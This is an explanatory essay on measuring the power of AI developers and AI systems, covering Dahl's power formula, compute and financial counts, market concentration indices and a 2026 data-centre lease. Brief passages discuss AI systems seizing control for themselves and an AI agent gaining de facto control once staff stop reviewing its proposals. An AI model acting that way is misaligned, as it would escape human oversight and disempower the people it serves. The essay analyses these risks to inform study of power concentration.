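# How to Measure the Power Held by an AI Developer or an AI System

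## What power is and what a measure of it must capture

Power is an actor's ability to secure outcomes it favours, even when others resist. In artificial intelligence (AI), the actors of most interest are the companies that build the leading models and, more recently, the models themselves, as software that acts with some independence. Attempts to measure the power of such an actor end up counting proxies, such as money, computer chips, customers and disputes won, and different proxies often give conflicting results.

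A lease from May 2026 shows how badly. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which had bought the AI developer xAI, rented out a whole data centre, Colossus 1, to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) put its size at more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia processors. Count the chips each company owns, and SpaceX ranks well above Anthropic, which owns very little of the hardware it uses. Count the chips each company uses, and the order flips. For the end of 2025, some months before the lease, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimated Anthropic's use at about 1.19 million H100-equivalents and that of SpaceX's AI arm at about 615,000, with error ranges that do not overlap. (An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing capacity, or "compute", equal to the peak speed of one Nvidia H100 chip.)

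Neither number shows what either company could make the other do. According to Fortune (2026), Musk wrote that SpaceX "reserves the right to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harms humanity, but the formal press release does not include this condition. Anthropic can end the agreement on three months' notice, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026), which drew on Reuters' reading of the companies' stock-market filings.

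### Weber's definition and Dahl's

The sociologist Max Weber, in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (1922), defined power as the probability that an actor in a social relationship can carry out his will "despite resistance, regardless of the basis on which this probability rests". Because power in this sense is a probability, an actor can hold it without having used it. It can also rest on any basis, including wealth, law, force or charm. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (Stead and Hobbs, 2026) adapts Weber's definition to AI and widens it slightly to include outcomes that nobody resists.

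In 1957 the political scientist Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power*, offered a version that someone could in principle calculate. A has power over B to the degree that A "can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do". The weight falls on "otherwise". Dahl imagined a man on a street corner who commands every driver to keep to the right. They all do, and he has no power over them, since they would have kept right anyway. A policeman who waves the same traffic down a side street does have power over it. Dahl wrote the difference as a subtraction:

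M = P(B does x, given that A acts) − P(B does x, given that A does not act)

If a student has a 1% chance of reading a book over the holidays, and a 99% chance if his professor threatens to fail him for not reading it, the professor's power over whether he reads it, M, is 0.98. If the threat changes nothing, M is zero. M can also be negative, as when a father's order to mow the lawn reliably makes his son go swimming instead.

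### The parts of a power relation

Dahl broke a power relation into four parts, and the Colossus lease has an example of each, with SpaceX as A and Anthropic as B. The *base* is whatever A could exploit to affect B, here the chips and their buildings. Dahl stressed that a base is inert, since a rack of processors changes nobody's conduct until someone offers it, withholds it or threatens to withhold it. Those acts are the *means*, and Musk's remark about reclaiming compute is one of them. The *scope* is the set of B's actions that A can affect. It might include Anthropic's product launches, but it presumably excludes most of the company's day-to-day work. The *degree* (Dahl's word was "amount") is M. Suppose Anthropic would withdraw a disputed product with probability 0.1 if SpaceX kept silent, and 0.5 if SpaceX threatened to end the lease. SpaceX's power is then 0.4, the difference between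 the two, for that product and that threat. The figures are invented, but a complete statement about power would have to specify all four parts.

Later writers added to the list. David Baldwin's *Power and International Relations*, a survey of how scholars of world politics use the concept, includes *domain*, the number of actors subject to A's influence, and *costs*, both to A and to B. SpaceX's domain includes Google as well as Anthropic, since both rent capacity from it. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month, so SpaceX would lose a large income by carrying out its threat, which makes the threat harder to believe. Losing the chips would also hurt Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, told developers that revenue and usage had grown at an 80-fold annual rate in early 2026, when the company had planned for tenfold.

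The same analysis shows that Anthropic also has power over SpaceX. The base of that power is the business Anthropic brings, and the means is the exit clause. SpaceX had told investors that the deal let it earn money from idle capacity. Two companies can hold power over each other through the same contract, and a single score for each company would hide that.

Dahl thought these relations could not be added up into a total. He could get ten students to turn up for a Friday examination almost without fail, while the New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the limit. He said no valid scale combines scope, number of people and change in probability to show which of them had more power. Baldwin makes the same point by noting that politics has no common unit like money, which lets people compare the value of a car with that of a haircut. The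 question "Which AI company is the most powerful?" therefore has no answer unless it specifies over whom and about what.

### Resources and results

Computer chips and cash are resources that a developer may use to get results, such as a supplier's price cut or a legislature's change of mind. Baldwin warns against treating resources as results, an error that some theorists call the vehicle fallacy. He compares a stock of resources to a hand of cards, which is good or bad only once the players know whether the game is poker or bridge. A million chips are a big advantage in a race to train the next model but may count for little in court.

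People still measure resources, mostly because resources are measurable. The political scientist John Mearsheimer offered a better reason. He argued that if power means getting results, nobody can measure it until the results are known. Baldwin calls this "simply wrong", and logically he seems right, since a probability exists before the event it concerns. But Mearsheimer's objection still matters in practice, because estimating Dahl's M requires data on comparable past attempts at influence, and there are few for AI companies. Resource counts will therefore stay in use as evidence about power. Baldwin himself accepts that a country with a large economy can probably influence more people on more issues than a country with a small one, other things being equal.

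### Power over others and the ability to do things

Dahl deliberately confined power to relations among people. Who Rules America, a website on the American power structure, calls this "distributive power", meaning who has power over whom. A company whose model designs a new drug has gained an ability, but not power in this sense, because nobody had to obey the company.

For most organisations, ability and influence differ little, because large undertakings need many willing people. *Extreme power concentration*, a research profile from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, points out that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million. Those people can refuse or leave, so leaders have to persuade them that the work is at least acceptable. Replacing them with AI workers would increase what leaders can do and also remove the hold that the human workers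 had over them. A measure of power in AI therefore has to cover ability as well as influence, even though Dahl's formula covers only influence.

### Nominal and de facto control

Nominal control is the right to decide, as written in law, share registers or contracts. De facto control is the ability to determine what is actually done, regardless of who holds that right. Dahl gives the example of the XYZ Corporation, whose president seems to be in charge because he announces policies and the senior officials comply at once. An investigator then finds that the head of the sales department had suggested every one of those policies to him beforehand. Dahl's solution is to check who acted first, since whoever exerts power must act before the people who respond. Weber had noticed something similar in politics, where rulers often appear formally as the servants of those they rule.

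The Colossus lease is unclear on this point. The filings that Reuters saw cap Anthropic's contract at $84.5 billion, which suggests a long and settled arrangement. But The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* took Musk's later description to mean a 180-day base term followed by cancellation at 90 days' notice, which would let SpaceX take the chips back if its own models needed them. There is also a right to reclaim compute from an AI that harms humanity, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, presumed that Musk himself would decide what counts as harm. Because SpaceX runs the building, it could cut off access whether or not a court would uphold that right.

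None of this lets SpaceX give orders to Anthropic's staff. Weber distinguished this kind of leverage from authority. A dominant bank may be able to dictate terms to smaller banks, but it has authority over them only if they obey its commands because they are commands. A supplier's leverage is still power, but of a narrower kind, and it does not appear on an organisation chart or share register.

### Developers, AI systems and the actors around them

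Measuring a developer's power requires different data from measuring an AI system's. A developer is an organisation with owners who can replace its managers, staff who can quit and suppliers who can stop supplying it, so measuring its power includes finding out which of these people hold the power that outsiders attribute to "the company". An AI system is software that may send messages, write and run code or spend money, with varying degrees of supervision.

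Dahl wrote his formula for human beings, so using it with software as A stretches it, though less than it might seem, because he also noted that M does not depend on A's intent. An investigator therefore doesn't have to decide whether a system wants anything before asking whether people act differently when it recommends something. It is harder to decide whether a result should be attributed to the system or to its developer. If an AI agent talks a supplier into a lower price because its developer's staff told it to, the result is attributable to the developer. But if the staff approve whatever the agent proposes and no longer read the proposals, the situation is like the XYZ case, with the agent in the sales chief's role.

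Around the developers stand other actors with power of their own:

- Chip makers design and manufacture the processors. Nvidia is the largest designer, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors, by Stead and Hobbs's figures.
- Cloud companies own data centres and rent out part of what is in them. Epoch AI estimates that five American technology companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. All except Meta are major cloud companies.
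- Frontier developers train models among the most capable in existence. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their compute. Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory sit inside companies that own it.
- States license, tax, buy, forbid and, at the extreme, seize.

One company can appear in several rows. Google designs chips, rents them out and runs a frontier developer, DeepMind. But Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) notes that much of Google's compute is not available to DeepMind, because Google rents it to other firms or uses it for other internal work.

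### Why anyone wants the measurement

Most of the demand for measuring AI power comes from worry about where AI might lead. Stead and Hobbs define extreme AI-driven power concentration as a scenario in which AI lets one actor or a small group gain enough power to severely disempower most people, creating "a self-reinforcing order that cannot be meaningfully contested or reversed". This power may be economic, political or military, or may consist of control over what people know. 80,000 Hours considers the danger serious but far from certain, because an early lead in automating AI research could grow until no competitor can catch up, or competition could keep strong models spread among many actors. It also distinguishes humans using AI to seize control from AI systems seizing it for themselves, but notes that some of the same dynamics could contribute to both.

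The definition has three components, *acquisition*, *disempowerment* and *entrenchment*. Each would need its own kind of measure, since a company could score high on acquisition for years with little change in the other two. Acquisition is the gathering of power, for example through better models than anyone else can use or through control of scarce chips. Counts of resources and gaps in capability are direct evidence of it. Disempowerment happens when other people's votes, wages or access to information stop giving them influence. Chip counts don't measure this, so detecting it requires comparing who gets their way now with who did before. Entrenchment concerns whether anyone could undo the arrangement. Stead and Hobbs list several routes to it, including leaders who no longer need a coalition of generals or board members because loyal AI systems carry out their orders, and societies that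 can no longer function without a particular system. Entrenchment is the hardest of the three to observe because a measure of it would have to estimate what would happen if people tried to reverse course.

### Four questions to put to every measure

Dahl conceded that researchers may have to use defective measures, and asked only that they know the defects. Researchers can find most of these defects by asking four questions.

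A measure of power must distinguish influencing a decision from merely agreeing with it. Dahl and two colleagues once ranked 34 United States senators by how much the Senate's decisions varied with their votes. Dahl later realized that a senator who always guessed the majority's view and voted with it would rank first, even though the Senate had power over him. He called this the problem of the chameleon. Such a measure would also overrate an AI company that endorsed every bill already certain to pass.

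*Is the data available?* The senators' study used recorded votes because the theory required a record of what each senator did beforehand, and nobody had kept one. AI companies disclose less than the Senate does, and OpenAI is the only frontier developer that has disclosed its computing capacity over time in terms of electrical power. Epoch AI estimates the others' capacity from spending, power use and analysts' reports, and its estimate for Google DeepMind ranges from about 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents.

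A measure of power should detect changes early. If entrenchment is as hard to reverse as Stead and Hobbs suppose, a measure that registers only finished results comes too late to help. Even resource counts lag. Epoch AI published its December 2025 estimates in September 2026, four months after the Colossus lease changed who was using which resources.

A measure of power should be hard to game. Once a regulation depends on a number, companies have a reason to lower that number without giving up any power. A rule that applied to developers owning more than a certain number of chips would miss Anthropic almost entirely, because it rents most of its chips, and would give other developers a reason to rent too.

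## Money and computing capacity

The simplest way to measure an actor's power is to add up its resources, which Dahl calls the bases of power. This method is attractive because accountants and engineers already produce most of the numbers. In November 2026 Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time. American securities law required it to publish its accounts beforehand, so anyone can now apply the method to a frontier developer's own figures.

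### Money

Anthropic's quarterly results and spending commitments come from its filings, as reported by Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). OpenAI is still private, so outsiders have to rely on leaks. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) takes the quarterly revenue from an unnamed person and the valuation from a funding round in progress. The loss is from Стаценко (2026), in *Выручка OpenAI в III квартале достигла $10 млрд*, and the spending forecast is from Parekh (2026), in *AI*. The 2025 revenue figures are from Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, and Stan (2026), in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*.

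| Line | Anthropic | OpenAI | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2025 | $4.6 billion | $13 billion | OpenAI |
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | $10 billion | Anthropic |
| Operating loss, same quarter | $0.6 billion | $10.9 billion (adjusted) | Anthropic |
| Value of the company, November 2026 | over $1.7 trillion | $1.25 trillion | Anthropic |
| Compute spending to the end of 2030 | $451.6 billion (signed) | about $750 billion (forecast) | OpenAI |

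Some of these comparisons are rough. The Straits Times notes that the two companies have historically calculated revenue differently. The loss figures also differ in kind, because only OpenAI's is adjusted. Excluding stock-based pay and some charitable charges, Anthropic made an adjusted profit of about $2.5 billion, or 15% of revenue. Anthropic's market value also changed during the day. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the first trade, at $111.50 a share, briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion. The shares closed about 13% below that price.

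Alphabet, Google's parent company, took in just over $400 billion in 2025, about thirty times OpenAI's revenue. Most of Alphabet's revenue came from advertising. Alphabet could spend that money on AI, but its revenue is a poor measure of how much it actually spends on AI.

Net profit would be the worst financial figure to use as a measure of power. Anthropic lost $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and $94 billion of that was an accounting charge related to financing agreements, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Investors held notes that they could convert into shares, so the notes became a bigger liability as the company's value rose. That rise in value would have lowered Anthropic's position in a ranking by net profit.

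Liquidity is a better guide to what a company could do next month. At the end of September, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, and the share sale raised roughly $81 billion more. The buyers got little control in return because a company organised by the founders has 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

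### Commitments

The largest numbers in the filings are spending commitments. By 10 November Anthropic had signed purchase and lease agreements worth $900.9 billion, most of it for compute. Of this, $70.7 billion falls due within 12 months of September 2026, and nearly all the spending after 2030 falls between 2031 and 2045. Anthropic's total therefore exceeds OpenAI's $750 billion if counted to 2045, but is far below it if counted only to 2030. The $900.9 billion may also understate future spending. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) found another $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated compute payments outside the total Anthropic had stated a week earlier.

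A commitment to buy computing capacity is an asset because it reserves scarce chips that rivals then cannot have, but it is also an obligation. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic must pay for much of its cloud capacity whether or not it uses it, while many of its customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. At the third quarter's pace, Anthropic would take in $68 billion over a year, slightly less than the $70.7 billion due. Its liquidity would easily cover the shortfall for a year or two, but it needs growth to make the later payments. Amodei has said that the company plans around a scenario near the tenth percentile of its growth forecasts, so that it can still pay if demand is lower than expected.

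The $900.9 billion obligation is both a strength and a weakness for Anthropic, because it also gives the company some power over its suppliers. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment, but by the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. The landlords can borrow to build because Anthropic has promised to pay, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). If Anthropic stopped paying, the landlords would still owe the debt.

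### From gigawatts to chips

Money buys compute after a delay and at changing prices, so some researchers count the compute directly. The best starting point is OpenAI's disclosed electrical capacity, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converts these figures into H100-equivalents in steps that readers can follow.

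1. Decide what the gigawatts measure. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI meant the power drawn by chips, servers and networking. If OpenAI meant the whole facility, cooling included, the final estimate would be up to 30% lower.
2. Assume a mix of chips for each year and use the manufacturer's specifications to work out how many the power could run. By the end of 2025 Epoch AI had Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips supplying most of OpenAI's compute.
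3. Convert each model of chip into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI divides the chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast by this standard, so a million of them count as 2.3 million.

By this estimate, OpenAI had about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 400,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Dividing its electric power by these figures gives a rough check. OpenAI needed about 2,000 watts per H100-equivalent in 2023 and about 1,100 in 2025, a drop one would expect because newer chips do more computation per watt. This also explains why OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year while its electric power only tripled each year. Epoch AI also divided the $16 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud compute in 2025 by plausible hourly prices and got a broadly similar estimate.

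Turning 1.7 million into a share of the world's compute requires an estimate of how many chips are running. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but some had not yet been installed. Epoch AI had no direct count of working chips, so it used the sales total from one or two quarters earlier.

| Assumed delay between sale and operation | Compute running at the end of 2025 | OpenAI's share |
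|---|---|---|
| None | 20 million | 8.5% |
| One quarter | 16 million | 10.6% |
| Two quarters | 12 million | 14.2% |

Epoch AI's published range of 10 to 15% corresponds to the two lower rows. The evidence on delay is mixed. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, reported in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and later that year that it took only weeks, which favours the lower share. But Nvidia may record a sale before the cloud company has received the chips, which would lengthen the real delay.

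The estimate for the five developers with the most compute has the same uncertainty. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had roughly 20 to 30% of the world's working compute. Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory add about 15%, on the guess that each uses half of its parent company's chips. Cloud companies running OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers may add up to 5% more. Epoch AI concluded that the five probably had less than half of the world's compute. That seems right as a best estimate, but the high ends of these figures add up to 50%, so the true share may not be below half.

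Epoch AI's September 2026 estimates for Anthropic and xAI fall within the looser ranges it gave in May, which were more than a million H100-equivalents for Anthropic and 600,000 to 700,000 for xAI. The share owned by the five big American technology companies had risen from 63% in early 2024 to 71%, according to Epoch AI. Forecasters outside the companies expected OpenAI and Anthropic to each have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, around three times OpenAI's capacity a year earlier.

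### Four ways to count the same chips

A company's compute can mean at least four things.

*Owned* compute belongs to the company, wherever it is located and whoever uses it. Google owns the most, about a quarter of the world total, or roughly 5 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI attributes this lead to the chips Google designs for itself.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing capacity. Rented capacity is hard to measure from public accounts because the largest deals are disclosed in the least detail. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* found that Anthropic's agreements with Google and Amazon appear in those suppliers' filings only as part of larger totals, while its smaller contract with SpaceX has its own entry.

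Compute *used by a frontier laboratory inside a larger firm* excludes what the firm's other businesses use. Google allocates about half of its AI compute to its cloud division and some of the rest to systems that recommend videos and other content. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's work gets slightly under half of Google's total, and is unsure whether DeepMind had more compute than OpenAI at the end of 2025. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, more than OpenAI rented, but by outside estimates it was using about half of its compute in mid-2025 to choose which posts and advertisements to show.

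*Hosted* compute is capacity that a cloud company manages and uses to run a developer's models. For example, Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure service. OpenAI receives part of the revenue but does not operate the machines. Counting hosted compute would raise OpenAI's compute total by around 25%, and by 50% at most.

The choice of count matters greatly for Colossus 1, which has the capacity of about 300,000 H100-equivalents. In the owned count, all of this capacity belongs to SpaceX both before and after the lease, while in the rented count it now belongs to Anthropic. Applied to the estimates for the end of 2025, the lease would cut the compute used by xAI from 615,000 to about 315,000 H100-equivalents and raise Anthropic's from 1.19 million to about 1.49 million. Anthropic would go from having about twice as much as xAI to nearly five times as much. The hosted count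 would not change, provided SpaceX only supplies the machines and does not sell access to Claude.

Mixing counts of owned and used compute can lead to errors. For example, adding SpaceX's owned compute to Anthropic's used compute counts Colossus 1 twice. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) avoids this by crediting chips to the owner or operator and leaving out tenants such as Anthropic. Used compute is the right count for judging who could train the next leading model, but ownership matters more for judging who could stop somebody else from training it.

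### A share that grows by a third each year

Epoch AI also worked out how quickly the leading developers could take over the world's compute. Suppose that two companies together have 20% of it and quadruple their compute every year, as OpenAI did in 2024 and 2025, while the world total triples. Each year their share grows by a factor of 4/3, so after *t* years it is:

share = 20% × (4/3)^*t*

That gives 41% after two and a half years and 84% after five, which Epoch AI rounds to about 80%. The formula reaches 100% after 5.6 years and does not make sense beyond that point.

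Epoch AI called the illustration naïve, and several things could make it fail well before that point. One is a small change in the growth rates. OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 implies that its electrical capacity will grow about 2.5-fold a year, down from threefold. If chips keep improving at the same pace, its compute would then grow about 3.3-fold a year, only 11% faster than a world total that triples, and its share would take more than six years to double. But the world total may slow down too, and if it grew only 2.5-fold a year, the ratio between the two growth rates would return to the original 4/3. The illustration is therefore sensitive to the difference between two uncertain growth rates, and Epoch AI had only about two years of data on either.

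The supply of chips sets another limit. While the leaders use a small part of the world's compute, they can grow by outbidding other users, although long-term contracts already commit much of the rest. Once they use most of it, they can grow only as fast as the industry builds more. Epoch AI calculated that sustaining fourfold growth from then on would require AI capital spending to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It thought this feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. Competition could also leave the leaders with less compute. Google and Meta have the money to compete for chips, and demand for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, directs compute to companies outside the leading group.

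### What the chips can buy

None of these counts measures influence, so the case for using them depends on how easily compute can be turned into influence. *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, from the AI policy institute IAPS, argues that this is easy. It compares compute to oil in the Second World War, which was scarce, concentrated, economically and militarily useful, and possible to withhold. Its best evidence is American export controls on chips, which show a state using compute to harm another country's companies. IAPS also expects compute to become easier to turn into influence if AI agents can do many kinds of mental work, since whoever has the chips could then run more AI workers.

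The usual objection is that clever engineering can replace chips. In 2024, the Chinese developer DeepSeek matched OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 with its V3 model, which cost about a tenth as much to train. IAPS replies that developers use such savings to train bigger models and serve more customers, and that no company working towards advanced AI has ever had enough compute. This is a persuasive argument that compute is valuable in general, but it doesn't show that a company with more chips has more power than one with fewer.

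Recent rankings suggest that companies differ greatly in how well they turn computing capacity into technical or commercial success. Meta owned more compute than OpenAI rented at the end of 2025, yet in May 2026 Epoch AI described it as spending heavily to catch up in frontier AI. Anthropic's cloud bill was reportedly just over 40% of OpenAI's in both 2024 and 2025, but its quarterly revenue was well ahead of OpenAI's by the autumn of 2026. A ranking of the three by chips or compute spending in December 2025 would have put Anthropic last. Chips still mattered to Anthropic, though, because its success with customers soon led it to seek more chips, including a rival's.

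A developer that rents compute also keeps it only as long as the provider agrees. As SpaceX first disclosed it, the Colossus contract ran to May 2029 and was worth up to $45 billion, but because of the 90-day exit clause, only about $3.75 billion was committed at any time. On the end-of-2025 figures, losing Colossus 1 would remove about a fifth of the compute Anthropic uses. Replacing it quickly would be expensive. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic attributed its operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 primarily to two items, the larger of which was $5.0 billion of compute on short-term contracts. The filing describes such compute as significantly more expensive than capacity bought years ahead.

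A more careful tally would also record how long the user of each block of chips can count on keeping it. For Colossus 1, that is three months. Anthropic's agreements with Amazon and Google run for roughly ten years, so a chip covered by one of them is a much more secure basis for power than an identical chip in Colossus 1.

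## Market shares and the concentration index

A developer's market share is the portion of business it has won among all sellers of the same kind of product, unlike counts of money and chips, which measure its resources. Competition authorities have long treated large shares as a warning sign, and they summarize all the shares in a market with a single score, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI).

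### How the index works

The HHI is the sum of the squared market shares, in percent:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A market with one firm scores 100² = 10,000, and a market with thousands of tiny firms scores close to zero. Squaring the shares gives big firms extra weight, so a firm with 40% of the market adds sixteen times as much as a firm with 10%. If four firms have 40, 30, 20 and 10%, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, here about 3.3.

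The index depends on who counts as one participant. If the firms with 40% and 30% of the market are in one country and the firms with 20% and 10% are in another, the country shares are 70% and 30%. The index is then 4,900 + 900 = 5,800, the equivalent of about 1.7 countries of equal size. Grouping firms always raises the index, even when no customer changes supplier, because the square of a sum is larger than the sum of the squares.

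Since 2023, the United States antitrust agencies have treated a market as highly concentrated when its concentration index is above 1,800, which is roughly the index of a market with 5.6 firms of equal size. Their 2010 guidelines set the threshold at 2,500, the index of a market with four equal firms.

The HHI also doesn't show which seller holds which share. It would stay the same if the market leader and its closest rival swapped all their customers. To assess one developer's position, an investigator has to look at that developer's share and use the HHI to judge how many comparable sellers its customers could turn to.

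### From models to minerals

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, applied the index to the whole chain of AI production, from finished models back to raw materials.

| Layer | Participants | Largest share | HHI | Equal participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | Firms | 19% | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud infrastructure | Firms | 63% (top three) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip-design software | Firms | 74% (top three) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
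| High-bandwidth memory | Firms | 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | Firms | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | Firms | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | 1.0 |
| Gallium production | Countries | 99% (China) | 9,804 | 1.0 |

High-bandwidth memory is the fast memory stacked beside an AI processor, and advanced packaging joins the two into one unit. Extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines print the finest circuits, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Gallium is a metal that some chips need in small amounts. Akimitsu concluded that public debate and regulators focus on models, the least concentrated layer, while the real chokepoints are earlier in the supply chain.

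Some layers have no score. For AI processors, Akimitsu had only the leading firm's share, 86%, though that share alone implies an index of roughly 7,400 or more. Electricity has no score because the main constraint is a wait of about five years to connect a new generator to the grid, which market shares don't measure.

Sources often list the big firms and group the rest as "others". Akimitsu keeps the others in the market total but does not square their combined share, in effect treating them as countless tiny firms. His scores are therefore lower bounds. In the four-firm example, treating the smallest firm as "others" would give 2,900 instead of 3,000. The error is also small in packaging, where the score would rise only from 8,100 to 8,200 if a single rival held all of the remaining 10%.

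Akimitsu also grades his confidence in each figure. A *measured* value comes from an official statistic or a direct count, such as each country's gallium output. A *derived* value is calculated from measured ones, and a *modeled* value is a documented estimate with stated assumptions. A *proxy* is a substitute with a known gap, such as cloud companies' revenue in place of their computing capacity. Model usage is also a proxy, so both layers that score below 1,800 have the weakest grade. The finding that competition is healthy at the model end therefore depends on the poorest data in the table.

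### Firms and countries

The table's last row measures countries instead of firms, which exaggerates the rise in concentration from models to minerals. Akimitsu also calculated the index for frontier-model output, using the research group Epoch AI's database of releases. The index across firms was about 490 in 2025, roughly what twenty developers with equal shares would produce. The index across countries rose from 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026.

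The 2026 figure covers only the 23 models released by July, and Akimitsu calls it provisional. In 2025, the last full year, Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 frontier models and American ones 68. Squaring the two countries' percentage shares and adding them gives about 4,040. This is a safer estimate, and it is still eight times the score by firm. Chinese models had about 66% of the activity on the platform Akimitsu used and American models 33%, which gives an index of about 5,400. By that measure, models are nearly as concentrated as cobalt refining, which scores 6,241. The rise in scores within the chip industry is unaffected, because memory, packaging and lithography are all scored by firm.

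*Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) compares whole blocs. It rates China as level in AI models with a "G7+" group of the United States and its partners, the G7+ as dominant in semiconductors and cloud infrastructure, and China as dominant in critical raw materials. This grouping puts TSMC, ASML and all three makers of high-bandwidth memory on the same side, although they answer to several governments.

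A country's total measures its power only if its government can direct the firms behind it. The American government has some of this ability. Goujon and colleagues report that export controls led to the shutdown of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for all users within days of its launch. China's share of usage is weaker evidence of power because much of it comes from open-weight models, which nobody can stop customers from using.

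### What other counts give

Thomas (2026), in *Market Share Analysis for Closed-Weight and Open-Weight AI Models*, considered four ways to calculate developers' shares: by turnover, tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), downloads and web traffic. He found that comparable data covering the whole market are hard to get because customers use models in so many ways.

Akimitsu's figure of 1,150 is based on token counts from OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models through one connection. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) acknowledges that the platform "isn't the whole market". Its data exclude companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, and its users are probably more inclined to compare models than most customers are, which would spread the shares more evenly.

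A similar service run by the web-hosting company Vercel gives a higher index. According to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026), Anthropic had 29.8% of tokens in July 2026, DeepSeek about 25%, OpenAI 12.8% and Google 10.7%. Those four shares give an index of about 1,790, compared with Akimitsu's 1,149 for the same month.

Measuring shares by spending instead of tokens changes the result much more. Anthropic received 65.1% of spending on Vercel in July, valued at list prices, and that share alone adds 4,238 to the index. On OpenRouter, open-weight models handled 78% of tokens in late November, but closed models received nearly three-quarters of the spending. The gap is so wide partly because AI agents reread their instructions and earlier work at each step, which adds many low-priced tokens to the count. OpenRouter found that the average request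 in October contained 86,200 tokens for agents and about 3,500 for human users, and that agents' tokens cost less than a third as much as human users' in November.

Company revenue also produces a high index. The Information's *Anthropic and OpenAI’s Share of AI Startup Revenues Rises to 89%* gives only the companies' combined share of 89%, but the index is lowest, at 3,960, if the two split that share equally. 凤凰网's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026) explains that Anthropic counts all sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own portion in some channels. Correcting for this difference would bring the companies' shares closer together but could not take the index below 3,960 if the 89% is right.

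A bigger problem is that the startup total leaves out Google. Given the two companies' third-quarter revenues of $17 billion and $10 billion, the index would fall below 1,800 only if many small developers had together sold at least $19.5 billion. If Google alone had made those sales, the index would still be above 3,333, the minimum for three firms.

Download counts cover only open-weight models, so they exclude Claude. *The Open-Weight AI War* (2026) reports figures from the model-sharing site Hugging Face for models with more than a billion parameters. In late 2025 Meta had 23.2% of downloads, Alibaba 20%, Mistral 6.8% and DeepSeek 3.8%. Another 15.6% went to individuals who had repackaged other people's models. A single download may serve a million people or none. DeepSeek's share of downloads was a small fraction of its later share of Vercel's tokens.

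Web traffic and similar usage counts mostly measure consumer use and miss models built into other companies' software. Fideres' *The AI Boom Is Following a Familiar Script* estimates that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini together rose from about 85% of consumer usage in 2025 to 91% in 2026. Even if the three split that 91% equally, they would score 2,760 on the concentration index.

The table below applies Akimitsu's method to each set of shares but does not square the shares of unlisted firms. Where a source gives only a combined share for several firms, the table divides it equally among them.

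| Unit | Shares from | HHI, at least | Equal firms, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier-model releases, 2025 | Akimitsu | 490 | 20 |
| Open-weight downloads, late 2025 | *The Open-Weight AI War* | 1,000 | 10 |
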